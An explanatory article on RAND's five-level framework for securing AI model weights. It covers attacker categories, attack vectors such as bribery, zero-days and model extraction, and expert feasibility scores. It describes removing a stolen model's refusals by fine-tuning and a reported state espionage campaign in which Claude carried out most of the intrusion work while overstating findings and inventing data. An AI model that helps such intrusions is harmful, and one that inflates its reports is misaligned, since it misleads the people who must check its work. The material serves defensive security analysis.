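# The RAND five-level framework for securing AI model weights

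## Why model weights need protecting, and how the RAND report came about

The RAND five-level framework is a scale for judging how well an AI developer protects its most advanced models from theft. It comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND. The report sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which run from a lone amateur to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system can stop, so a system at SL3 should hold against an OC3 operation. AI companies, governments and standards bodies have since used the levels to state how much security a model has or should have.

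The model weights that RAND wants developers to protect are stored as a very large file. A language model produces text by putting its input through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The developer starts with arbitrary values, and a training program adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the model predicts well. RAND uses "weights" for every number a model learns in training, including the smaller set that engineers call biases. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, RAND cites an estimate that the weights take up terabytes of storage.

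### What a thief gains

Most of the money goes into training. RAND's figures, now dated, put the cost of training GPT-4 at a reported $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years by one estimate (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year) and, by rumour, more than ten terabytes of training data. Running a finished model (inference) cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. RAND converts this to $0.0065 per word, which must be a slip, because three words make about four tokens and the figure is therefore roughly the price of a thousand words. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the reported $78 million would have paid for some 16 trillion tokens. Costs have risen since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights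 the developer keeps to itself, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

A thief avoids nearly all of this expense. Rebuilding the model would require the chips, the data and the many improvements in method that went into the original. According to RAND, someone who holds the weights needs only hardware for inference and the model's architecture, the plan that fixes how the weights fit together. RAND thinks an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, was a little more cautious in an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that the weights do not always reveal the architecture completely and that the thief also needs some skill in machine learning, but he regarded these obstacles as minor next to the cost of training. That seems right for a state or a rich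 company. It is less clear for a small group, which would need a good deal of specialised hardware to run a model of several terabytes at all and would probably pay more than the half-cent price.

Theft also ends the developer's control. A company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the weights on its own machines, monitors how customers use the model, and can cut off those who misuse it. It also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief can run the stolen copy on private machines, where the developer can't monitor its use, and can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of further training. Nevo says researchers learned from the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama weights how poorly such refusals hold up once outsiders have the weights.

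This puts a thief in a different position from a user who talks a model out of its refusals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that clever prompts can produce unsafe behaviour for a while, but do not give the user a fully unrestricted copy to pass on to others. No one can reliably recall such a copy. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the US government would cope with AI emergencies and warned that a theft or leak of a powerful model's weights could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond. The paper called for protections to be in place before anyone builds sufficiently capable systems.

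Luisa Rodriguez objected to Nevo that a stolen model should quickly lose its value, because new models soon overtake old ones. Nevo replied that this depends on what the thief wants. In a contest between countries the value does fade, though a theft might still give the thief years of advantage. For someone who wants to do harm, the model's age hardly matters, because a model that can help its user do something terrible can still do so after the developer releases a better one.

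Others doubted that model weights needed protecting. VentureBeat's article on the interim RAND report, *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, quoted William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, who thought it "too late" to worry about leaks because people already knew how to train models and gave the weights away. It also cited a Stanford policy brief that found little evidence so far that openly released models added risk compared with closed models or older technology. Both points concern the models of 2023. Nevo said those models did not worry him, and Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, accepted that the open models of the day did not pose the biggest risks. They were worried about the models of the next few years. Nevo thought it "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance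 within two years. Clinton was already spending almost half his time protecting the one file that held the weights of Anthropic's model, Claude. He was less concerned about losing intellectual property than about the technology reaching people who would misuse it.

Few thefts of model weights are on record. RAND counts at least one case, and "arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The first is Llama, and the second is Miqu, a model by the French company Mistral that leaked in early 2024. Nevo plays both down because Meta was giving Llama to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it anyway, and Mistral had shared Miqu quite freely with a customer, whose employee leaked it. Neither company was guarding its model as a critical secret, so these leaks are weak evidence of how a well-guarded model would fare. The *International AI Safety Report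 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed.

### Why RAND chose the weights, and what it assumed

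Developers also have source code, training data and research ideas worth stealing, but RAND started with the weights for two reasons. Every costly ingredient of training contributes to them, and they are easier to guard than the rest. Many researchers and engineers need to know a model's architecture to do their jobs, and any of them can carry it out of the building in their heads, but nobody memorises terabytes of numbers. Training data often come from the public web or commercial sellers, so the developer has less exclusive control over them. The developer's systems use the weights constantly, but most uses do not require anyone to read the file freely, so the developer can put it behind an interface that lets people run the model and resists copying. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report that Nevo co-wrote, makes the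 same contrast with ideas, which cannot be isolated as a single digital object and can sometimes be given away in a brief conversation.

RAND assumes that the models it wants to secure are large and still growing, which makes copying easier to notice or prevent. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours to send, and a determined attacker could well finish before being stopped. If the defender limits the outgoing connection to one megabit per second, the same transfer takes about three months. Size is therefore a real obstacle only if the defender limits or monitors outgoing traffic.

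The second assumption makes defence harder. Customers expect to reach a commercial model online at any hour, usually through an API (an interface through which other programs send it requests), so the developer cannot simply lock it away on an isolated machine. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers. It expects its findings to apply to other advanced models that are large and constantly online, but less well to a small specialised model that fits on a memory stick.

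The report does not cover openly released models, as SecurityWeek noted, because RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies once anyone can download the weights. RAND does not say which models developers should release, or which level a given model needs. It says that depends on what the model can do, whether those abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can already get comparable abilities elsewhere. Some models, it says, may need no protection. The report also leaves out sabotage of a model, misuse through the ordinary customer interface, and ways governments might help.

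### From interim report to final report

RAND published an interim report in 2023, written by Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny. For the final report, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley joined as authors, and Matheny moved to the acknowledgements. All the final authors worked at RAND except Lahav, who was co-founder and chief executive of Pattern Labs, an AI security company. The company is now called Irregular, and its page about the report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists him as chief executive.

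The report came from RAND's Meselson Center, which Nevo directed and which studies biological threats and emerging technologies. Gifts from RAND supporters, whom the report does not name, funded the work. Nevo said it took more than a year. The team relied heavily on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, so the companies whose security the scale measures helped shape it.

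RAND announced the final report on 30 May 2024 in a newsletter titled *One Way to Make AI More Secure*. In June it issued a revised version with added acknowledgements, corrected formatting and an addition to the appendix that describes the attack methods in detail. RAND lists no changes to the levels.

The interim report listed about 40 attack methods, and the final version lists 38. In the passage VentureBeat quoted, the interim text described the methods as "actively executed", without exceptions. The final text claims real-world use for "the vast majority" of them and offers only similar or analogous cases for a few. Both versions make the same central argument, in nearly the same words, that the weights uniquely represent the result of many costly prerequisites.

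### The problem the authors set out to solve

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in December OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Both are frontier safety frameworks, published policies that tie a developer's safeguards, including security, to how dangerous its models' capabilities are. Such a policy can name the attackers the company means to resist, but an outsider who reads it still does not know what the company has to build to resist them, or whether what it has built is enough.

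RAND saw this as a problem of shared understanding. Each company has its own view of the threat and its own defences, and has good reasons not to publish the details. This is tolerable as long as a theft would hurt only the company. But if a theft could endanger the public, one security team's idiosyncratic view may have consequences far beyond the company, and officials need a way to discuss security with the company. RAND argued that this discussion requires a shared account of how much security different measures actually provide.

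RAND drew on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework and on ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the nonprofit MITRE. But it built its own structure because it wanted categories specific to AI and a text that people outside the security industry could follow. It also wanted to include high-priority operations by states, which discussions of commercial security often leave out.

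RAND's vocabulary has spread to some degree. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that bases its security measures on RAND's recommendations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers promise to secure their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insider threats, RAND's title for its third category of attacker, while others have made no public commitment on security.

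### Some security terms

A hypothetical theft that Nevo described to Rodriguez and Harris illustrates several of the computer security terms RAND's levels rely on. An attacker runs malicious code on an employee's computer by sending him a message or luring him to a web page. The attacker then moves on to the company's servers, finds the weights and sends out a copy. This last step is exfiltration, which means copying data out of a system without permission. Each distinct method that helps the attacker reach or copy the weights is an attack vector. Some of RAND's 38 vectors, such as bribing an employee, don't require a computer.

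A system's attack surface is every point at which someone can attack it, and it extends well beyond the company's own machines. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, attackers hid a backdoor in updates to a network management product. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers then planted malicious software in more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. Experts attribute the operation to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. Nevo thinks a defender can prevent any specific attack, but that the number of possible attacks makes defence difficult.

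A web browser should not let a page run whatever code it likes, so the imagined attacker needs a flaw in the browser. A flaw that the browser's maker does not know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Defenders cannot patch such a flaw, but they can use several defences at once, which engineers call defence in depth. Suppose an attacker has one chance in ten of getting past each of three defences. The chance of getting past all three is then one in a thousand, provided that the defences fail independently. If one stolen password opens all three, the chance is one in ten again. Independent security layers are therefore meant to ensure that an attacker who has beaten one defence still has to beat each of the others. Even independent layers may not be enough against a state that holds 50 or 100 zero-days, a case that worried Nevo.

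An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, which makes theft much harder, though RAND counts digital access to such networks among its attack vectors. Weights can be encrypted in storage, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps them protected during processing, even from the machine's operator. RAND included confidential computing among its urgent recommendations but acknowledged that it was harder to carry out than the others.

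An insider threat comes from someone who already has legitimate access, such as an employee. Nevo gives the example of an AI company head who has 50 employees and is 98% sure that any given employee would not steal the weights. If all 50 can read the file, the chance that none of them leaks it is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third. This calculation assumes that the employees act independently and that the manager's confidence matches the true probability, so the real odds may be much better. But it shows why RAND tells developers to reduce the number of people with access, however much they trust each one.

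## Five categories of attacker, defined by people, time and money

Defences that stop an amateur will not stop an intelligence service, so RAND classifies attacks before it recommends any controls. Attackers differ in money, skill, numbers, infrastructure and whether they already have a way into the company. RAND combines these differences into one scale of operational capacity, which it acknowledges is a simplification. It wanted distinct levels because companies and officials were trying to set stricter security requirements for more capable models, and they cannot do that without some notion of increasingly capable attackers.

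RAND defines the five categories as follows.

| Category and title | People | Skill | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and state resources | Prior access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | None |
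| OC3: cybercrime syndicates | 10 | Experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure | None |
| OC3: insider threats | Not stated | Much less than the syndicates | Not stated | Much less than the syndicates | Much less than the syndicates | Significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in several professions, including cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Not stated |
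| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Years ahead of the public state of the art in those professions | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure built over decades, plus the state resources listed for OC4 | State-level access built over decades |

The figures are upper limits, because each definition covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the one described. Three people with $50,000 therefore exceed OC2 and count as OC3, although they fall far short of the ten professionals with a million dollars described there. Each category also includes the capacities of all those below it.

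RAND treats the category titles as intuitive examples, and the written definitions take precedence. A criminal organisation with a hundred specialists, $10 million and a government that protects it from prosecution would belong in OC4, even though OC3 is titled "cybercrime syndicates".

RAND treats attackers as lying on a continuum, so the cut-offs between its five categories, such as $1 million, are somewhat arbitrary. It advises readers to find the category that best fits the operation they fear and to adjust their defences where the fit is poor.

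From OC1 to OC5, budgets rise by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100. If "several" and "years" both mean four, the five operations take roughly 4, 20, 800, 25,000 and a million working days, so labour rises by factors of about 5, 40, 30 and 40. Comparing budgets alone therefore makes the step from OC3 to OC4 look smaller than it is. An OC4 operation has $100,000 per person for a full year, the same amount that an OC3 operation has for several months. In a rich country, $100,000 would barely pay a specialist for a year, and RAND does not say whether the budgets include salaries.

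Part of the explanation is that states have already paid for much of what they use. Analysts often price an attack by what its tools would cost to buy or develop, for example $500,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. RAND warns that this is misleading for states, which maintain such tools and can reuse them many times, so each additional attack costs far less. The more important difference between OC3 and OC4 is that OC4 attackers have things a criminal group would struggle to buy at any price, such as legal cover and access to a country's communications networks.

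### One group, several categories

RAND classifies operations, so the same group can fall into different categories at different times. For example, one member of a government hacking group might spend a few weeks and a few thousand dollars sending the same malicious email to thousands of companies and taking whatever comes back. This is OC2, which includes untargeted or low-priority attacks by capable groups. If the government later wants the weights of one AI company's model, the group might assign a hundred people to the job for a year with a budget of $10 million, and some of them might recruit informants or break into buildings. That operation is OC4. If the theft becomes one of the government's top priorities, and it commits a thousand people and a billion dollars over several years, the operation is OC5.

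In an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo said that OC4 operations are the most that most countries can manage, but that a few countries carry them out routinely, as the "quantity-over-quality version" of their work. He compared OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special forces. So to work out which category it faces, a company has to estimate how many people and how much time and money its enemies would devote to attacking it in particular, as well as knowing who they are. That estimate can change as its models become more valuable.

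A single operation is harder to define when one effort reaches many victims. In the SolarWinds operation, the attackers compromised one supplier's software update, which gave them a way into thousands of organisations. Nevo says that operators then controlled each intrusion into a chosen target by hand. The attackers spent almost nothing on a typical organisation that installed the update, although the way in was the work of a state-sponsored group. RAND's budgets are for "the specific operation", which seems to mean the whole effort, and that reading is more useful to a defender. But it also casts some doubt on the OC2 example, because a state-backed group may use good tools even in a careless campaign, whereas the OC2 definition allows only personal infrastructure.

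### Why insiders share a category with crime syndicates

OC3 includes both crime syndicates, which have professionals and money but start outside the company, and insiders, such as a senior member of the research team, who may have little money and no hacking skill but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND groups them because robust defence against either takes about the same investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. Nevo gave a second reason, which is that a company should expect both to get past its first line of defence and therefore needs further defences behind it. The insider already works behind that line, and attackers at the syndicate's level begin to have zero-days.

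RAND places insiders in OC3 because of what the defender must spend to guard against them, whereas it defines the other categories by the attacker's resources. Based on money and time alone, most insiders would belong in OC1 or OC2.

Because RAND places insiders in OC3, a system at SL2, the security level matched to OC2, need not stop anyone on the company's own staff. A company could therefore truthfully claim to meet SL2 and still lose its weights to one unhappy employee. RAND notes that insiders are among the biggest risks for such a system, and the experts it interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger. A claim to stop OC3 operations covers both criminals and insiders, and a company might be much better at keeping criminals out than at watching its researchers. RAND's SL3 example includes measures for both.

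The categories fit less well when an outsider uses an insider. RAND considers bribery and extortion feasible for OC3 operations, but a syndicate that has bribed a researcher has both the million dollars and the access, which is more than either OC3 description allows. States recruit insiders too. Ana Montes had a clerical job at the US Department of Justice and spoke openly against US policy in Central America. Cuban intelligence noticed and approached her, and she gave it US secrets from 1985 to 2001, including the identities of undercover officers. Nevo says she agreed with the cause, so Cuba did not need to deceive her. A security team that saw only a disaffected employee would have put her in OC3, although a foreign intelligence service was directing her.

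RAND could have graded access separately from resources, which would have described these cases better. But that would have produced a grid instead of five labels, and RAND wanted terms that people outside the security industry could use. The grouping seems reasonable as a guide to how much a company should spend, but it describes the attackers poorly. A developer that says it can stop OC3 operations should say separately what it has done about its own staff.

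### Evidence on the scale of state operations

Nevo said defenders see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 operations a year, and that capable companies can usually detect and stop them. Fewer OC3 operations are known, though enough for a decent understanding. He described "huge uncertainty" about the levels above OC3. Some experts told the RAND team that standard industry practice would protect a company from the most capable states, while others said that no physically possible defense would. Nevo thinks past breaches clearly rule out the first view. He considers the second slightly overstated, because states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them.

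RAND supports its account of states' cyber capabilities with a few public figures. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital implants, according to documents reported by the *Washington Post*. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020 and another $2.6 billion to training. In 2023 Christopher Wray, then FBI director, implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea allegedly spent 10% to 20% of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million.

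These figures fit RAND's claim that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A hundred such operations would need 10,000 people and at most $1 billion, well within the American budget and the Chinese workforce. But RAND does not say how large the 231 operations of 2011 were, and many may have been much smaller than OC4. Wray gave his figure to the House subcommittee that handles the FBI's funding, so he had reason to stress the size of the threat. The North Korean figure comes from press coverage of a defector's warnings in 2015.

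The evidence for OC5 is thinner. These figures are all national totals or counts, and none documents a single operation with a thousand people and a billion dollars. An OC5 operation that spent its full budget over four years would cost $250 million a year, between a third and two thirds of North Korea's alleged spending on all its cyber operations. This is consistent with RAND's view that only the most capable states run such operations, and that they run only a handful. The round numbers for OC5 are best read as expert judgement about the order of magnitude.

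The claim that OC5 operations draw on expertise years ahead of public knowledge has better historical support. In the late 1980s, researchers published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of breaking ciphers. IBM later disclosed that its staff had found the method in the mid-1970s, and that the US National Security Agency already knew about it then and persuaded the company to keep it secret. Nevo says the agency could undermine almost any encryption for well over a decade. Outsiders usually learn of such leads many years later, so they can't easily tell how large the lead is today.

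States can also obtain zero-days by law. Nevo cited Chinese regulations that require any researcher or organisation with a presence in China to report software flaws to the government, which passes them to its offensive cyber units. This advantage does not depend on how much an operation spends, which is another reason not to judge state attackers by their budgets. RAND mostly assumes that the state is foreign and is trying to steal the weights in secret. Protecting them would be significantly harder for a company whose own government was willing to use its powers against it.

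### Whether headcount still measures capacity

RAND published these definitions in 2024, when an intrusion needed skilled people at nearly every step. In a later RAND paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that the shortage of such people has done more than anything else to keep cyberattacks from having strategic effects. He expects AI agents, systems that pursue goals with some autonomy, to ease this shortage. He writes mainly about cyberattack as an instrument of state power rather than about theft, but RAND's figures for people and time measure the same shortage.

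The best-documented case so far is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's Claude model to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work of intrusions against about 30 organisations. Human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group relied mostly on publicly available tools and wrote software to coordinate them.

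If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, ten operators could in principle do as much as 50 to 100 could before, which is the difference in headcount between OC3 and OC4. The calculation is only rough, because the percentages are Anthropic's estimates from its own records and describe a share of the activity, much of which human hackers might never have bothered with. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to check its results. The attackers were already well resourced, so the campaign is good evidence that a state can save labour but weaker evidence that a small group can now do what a state does, though Anthropic believes that less experienced groups potentially can.

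The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, drew a more limited lesson in *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*. It pointed out that Claude could not have done this without the attackers' custom software, and that the campaign exploited existing weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. On this reading, AI lets attackers attempt more break-ins, but sound security still keeps them out. That is somewhat reassuring for a company with strong defences, but it doesn't settle how to define the categories, because an attacker who can attempt many more break-ins with the same staff has more capacity.

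Anthropic later gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers had used only about as many techniques as groups it rated as medium risk. The campaign differed from other misuse Anthropic had observed because an AI agent coordinated the attack. Anthropic also noted that ATT&CK, the MITRE catalogue that influenced RAND's list of attack vectors, had no entries for this kind of behaviour. Counting techniques therefore understated the danger in this case, and counting people could do the same.

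AI models are quickly getting better at cyber tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, rates these tasks by how long a human expert would need and estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI reported that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. Mythos Preview also completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on small company networks, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. Two years earlier, according to an AISI statement quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*,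 the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

These results are hard to translate into RAND's categories. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, which is less time than even an OC1 attacker has. The simulated networks had no active defences, and the model started from inside them. The tests therefore cannot show whether an AI system could do what ten professionals do over several months against a company that actively defends itself. But they understate the models' abilities in one respect, because AISI capped the amount of text each model could process per task to keep the results comparable. An attacker can also run many copies at once. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) lists launching additional copies as one way such an agent might improve its own capabilities. An attacker's headcount would then depend largely on how much computing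 it could pay for.

The most direct evidence about attackers at the bottom of the scale comes from *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study for AISI. In the study, 157 participants attempted a set of hacking challenges, and a randomly chosen half could use AI. Differences between the groups on complete attacks were mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Half of those with AI access met refusals, which slowed them down. This suggests that the 2025 models the participants used, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did not turn amateurs into OC3 attackers, but AISI's results suggest that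 later models are considerably stronger.

RAND's definitions can cover some of this. Because they compare operations, a single person whose AI agents match ten experienced professionals over several months already counts as OC3. Hobbyists would then no longer be a reliable example of OC1, but RAND has said that its examples do not determine an attacker's category. The categories could stay the same while more people became able to mount OC3 operations, and a company that expected only OC2 attacks would need to prepare for stronger ones.

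RAND does not say what equipment the ten professionals in OC3 have. If they use the tools of 2024, OC3 is a fixed level of capability that a growing number of attackers can reach. If they use whatever tools professionals currently have, OC3 becomes more dangerous each year, and defences that stopped it in 2024 may no longer do so. The capability described by OC5 clearly advances over time, since its definition refers to expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. RAND's feasibility scores, which estimate how likely each category is to succeed with each method of attack, suggest that the other categories advance too. The scores describe feasibility at the time of writing, and RAND expected some of them to change substantially. If the categories do advance, RAND could keep the definitions but would need to revise the scores and the controls that depend on them.

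RAND does not appear to have revised the categories or proposed a revision, and no one else seems to have suggested new cut-offs. In RAND's later work on AI and cyberattacks, Aguirre and colleagues sorted participants by skill tier instead of OC level, and *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) offered governments a way to make decisions about AI systems that can plan and execute attacks. The case for a revision looks strongest for OC1 to OC3, which RAND separates mainly by labour, skill and money. It is weaker for OC4 and OC5, because an AI agent cannot give a criminal group legal immunity or decades of access to communications networks.

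## Thirty-eight ways to steal weights, scored for each attacker

Knowing an attacker's headcount and budget is not enough for a company to know what it has to defend, so RAND listed 38 attack vectors and estimated how likely each of the five categories of operation was to succeed with each one. RAND later used the resulting 190 scores to help decide which controls belong at which security level.

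RAND expected security professionals to recognise most of the entries on the list, but found that even some senior experts either did not know about certain tools that states use or assumed those tools could not work.

### How a method got onto the list

RAND collected candidate attack methods mainly from published work and expert interviews. It included a method if it found a case of someone using it successfully against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified that attackers had used it but the evidence was not public. Several AI-specific methods are on the list because experts thought them likely. Based on testimony, RAND also included a small number of advanced methods that some states use.

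RAND relied partly on an analogy for model extraction, a vector in which an attacker works out a model's weights from its answers. It compared this to an attack on the algorithm that originally authenticated phones on GSM mobile networks. The designers meant to keep the algorithm's key secret, but outsiders could recover it by using the algorithm repeatedly. The analogy shows that this kind of leak is possible, but a key is far smaller than terabytes of weights.

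Outsiders cannot check private testimony, but a list restricted to public cases would miss some of what the most secretive attackers do, whom companies know least about.

### The nine groups

RAND sorts the vectors into nine groups, mainly for readability. Four of the groups, with 15 vectors in total, cover digital break-ins that any company might face.

- **Running unauthorised code (four vectors).** The attacker makes a company's device carry out the attacker's commands. The vectors range from old flaws that the company has neglected to patch to a large supply of zero-days. In Operation Triangulation, attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, which is itself a security company.
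- **Compromising existing credentials (four).** The attacker obtains a password, key or other proof of identity that belongs to a legitimate user. In 2022 an attacker got into Uber with deceptive messages aimed at particular people, and allegedly breached the game developer Rockstar Games in a similar way days later.
- **Undermining the access control system (four).** The attacker defeats the system that checks credentials. In 2011 an intruder breached DigiNotar, a company whose certificates helped web browsers to tell genuine sites from fakes. The false certificates that followed exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users.
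- **Bypassing the primary security system (three).** The attacker finds a way in that the security team has overlooked, such as a forgotten copy of the data. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally made 38 terabytes of confidential data public, including backups of employees' computers, because an access token opened up more than the company intended. This was an exposure and not a theft, but it involved more than enough data to show that terabytes can escape by mistake.

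The fifth group contains five vectors specific to AI. Some exploit the software and hardware that developers use to build and run models, and others use a model's answers to reconstruct its weights or imitate its behaviour. Attackers have used flaws in Ray, a framework many leading AI companies use, to compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing power. RAND says real cases in this group are still scarce, but thinks AI infrastructure is probably more vulnerable than other infrastructure because it is so new.

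The other four groups contain 18 vectors, many of which rely on physical presence or on people.

- **Nontrivial access to data or networks (three).** This includes eavesdropping, reaching air-gapped networks, and side-channel attacks, which infer information from the sounds, electrical signals or other traces that a machine gives off. The CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy.
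- **Unauthorised physical access (seven).** These vectors run from leaving infected devices where employees will find them to a military takeover of the building. At the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, attackers posing as overnight cleaners planted devices that recorded keystrokes, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.
- **Supply chain attacks (three).** The attacker compromises a supplier in order to reach its customers. In the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, attackers first got into a heating and air-conditioning contractor and used its access to Target's network. They exposed the financial information of 110 million customers.
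- **Human intelligence (five).** The attacker recruits, pressures or plants people, or gains leverage over the whole organisation. Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who spied for Moscow, claimed that he did it purely for money, though people who knew him suggested other motives.

The groups overlap, and a serious operation usually combines several of them. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used at least four zero-days. According to Yahoo News reports that RAND cites, the operation also attacked five vendors and set up front companies to get a mechanic into the plant. The mechanic allegedly carried the malware in on a USB device. The operation therefore involved at least three of the nine groups, and strong defenses against software flaws alone would not have protected a company from the mechanic.

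### How RAND arrived at the scores

The scores come from expert judgement. RAND interviewed eight senior information security staff and six other senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government national security personnel who specialise in information security, six prominent experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier AI organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. These groups add up to 32 people, but the report's conclusion gives 31, which is probably a slip.

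This panel knew a great deal about computers and AI. It is less clear how much its members knew about breaking into buildings or recruiting spies, which together account for 12 of the 38 vectors, though the government staff may have known a lot.

RAND first asked the experts for estimates. In later rounds it showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally it held in-person workshops to discuss the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The final scores are therefore what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, not mathematical averages.

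This was a sensible way to use busy experts' time, but it has drawbacks. People who see a tentative number tend to stay close to it. If an expert left a score unchanged, that could mean they agreed with it or had no opinion. The table also doesn't show how many opinions went into each score or how much they differed, and some scores may reflect the views of only a few people.

RAND overruled experts when evidence directly contradicted them, for example when someone called a method infeasible for a category but several attackers in that category had already used it. This seems right, but it probably raises the scores slightly overall, because a lack of known cases can hardly refute an expert who calls a method feasible.

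### What a score means

Each score represents a range for the probability that a single operation using the vector succeeds. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20% to 40%, 3 means 40% to 60%, 4 means 60% to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%. RAND gave the experts a set of definitions so that they would all answer the same question, and the scores are easy to misread without them.

The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with ordinary, widely available security, equivalent to SL1. For vectors aimed at a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed the victim had that defence. A company with much better security should therefore face lower odds than the table gives, at least for the methods its defences address.

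Partial progress counts as success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions does not count, because it opens no path towards them. This rule matters a great deal for side-channel attacks, since an attacker could use one to obtain the key that decrypts the weights. Many people consider it infeasible to leak an entire set of weights this way, given how large the weights are and how slow the leak is.

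The probability also accounts for whether the weakness exists at the target, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to do so despite the costs and risks. A low score can therefore reflect reluctance rather than difficulty. RAND says a military takeover of a facility would not be too difficult for a state, but scores it only 2 even for OC5, presumably because the attacker could expect serious retaliation.

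Finally, each score describes whichever member of the category is best at the method. This affects OC3 most, because that category includes both crime syndicates and insiders, and its column combines the strengths of both, which few real attackers would have. The note under the table instead describes the score as the chance for "a single arbitrary actor" from the category. The fuller definition, based on the best member, is safer to use because the experts worked from it.

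### What the table reveals

These ten rows from RAND's table show how differently the vectors behave as attackers become more capable.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving employees) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using single zero-days, found or bought | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having a large stock of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Misconfigured systems or neglected security policies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
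| Spare, poorly protected copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
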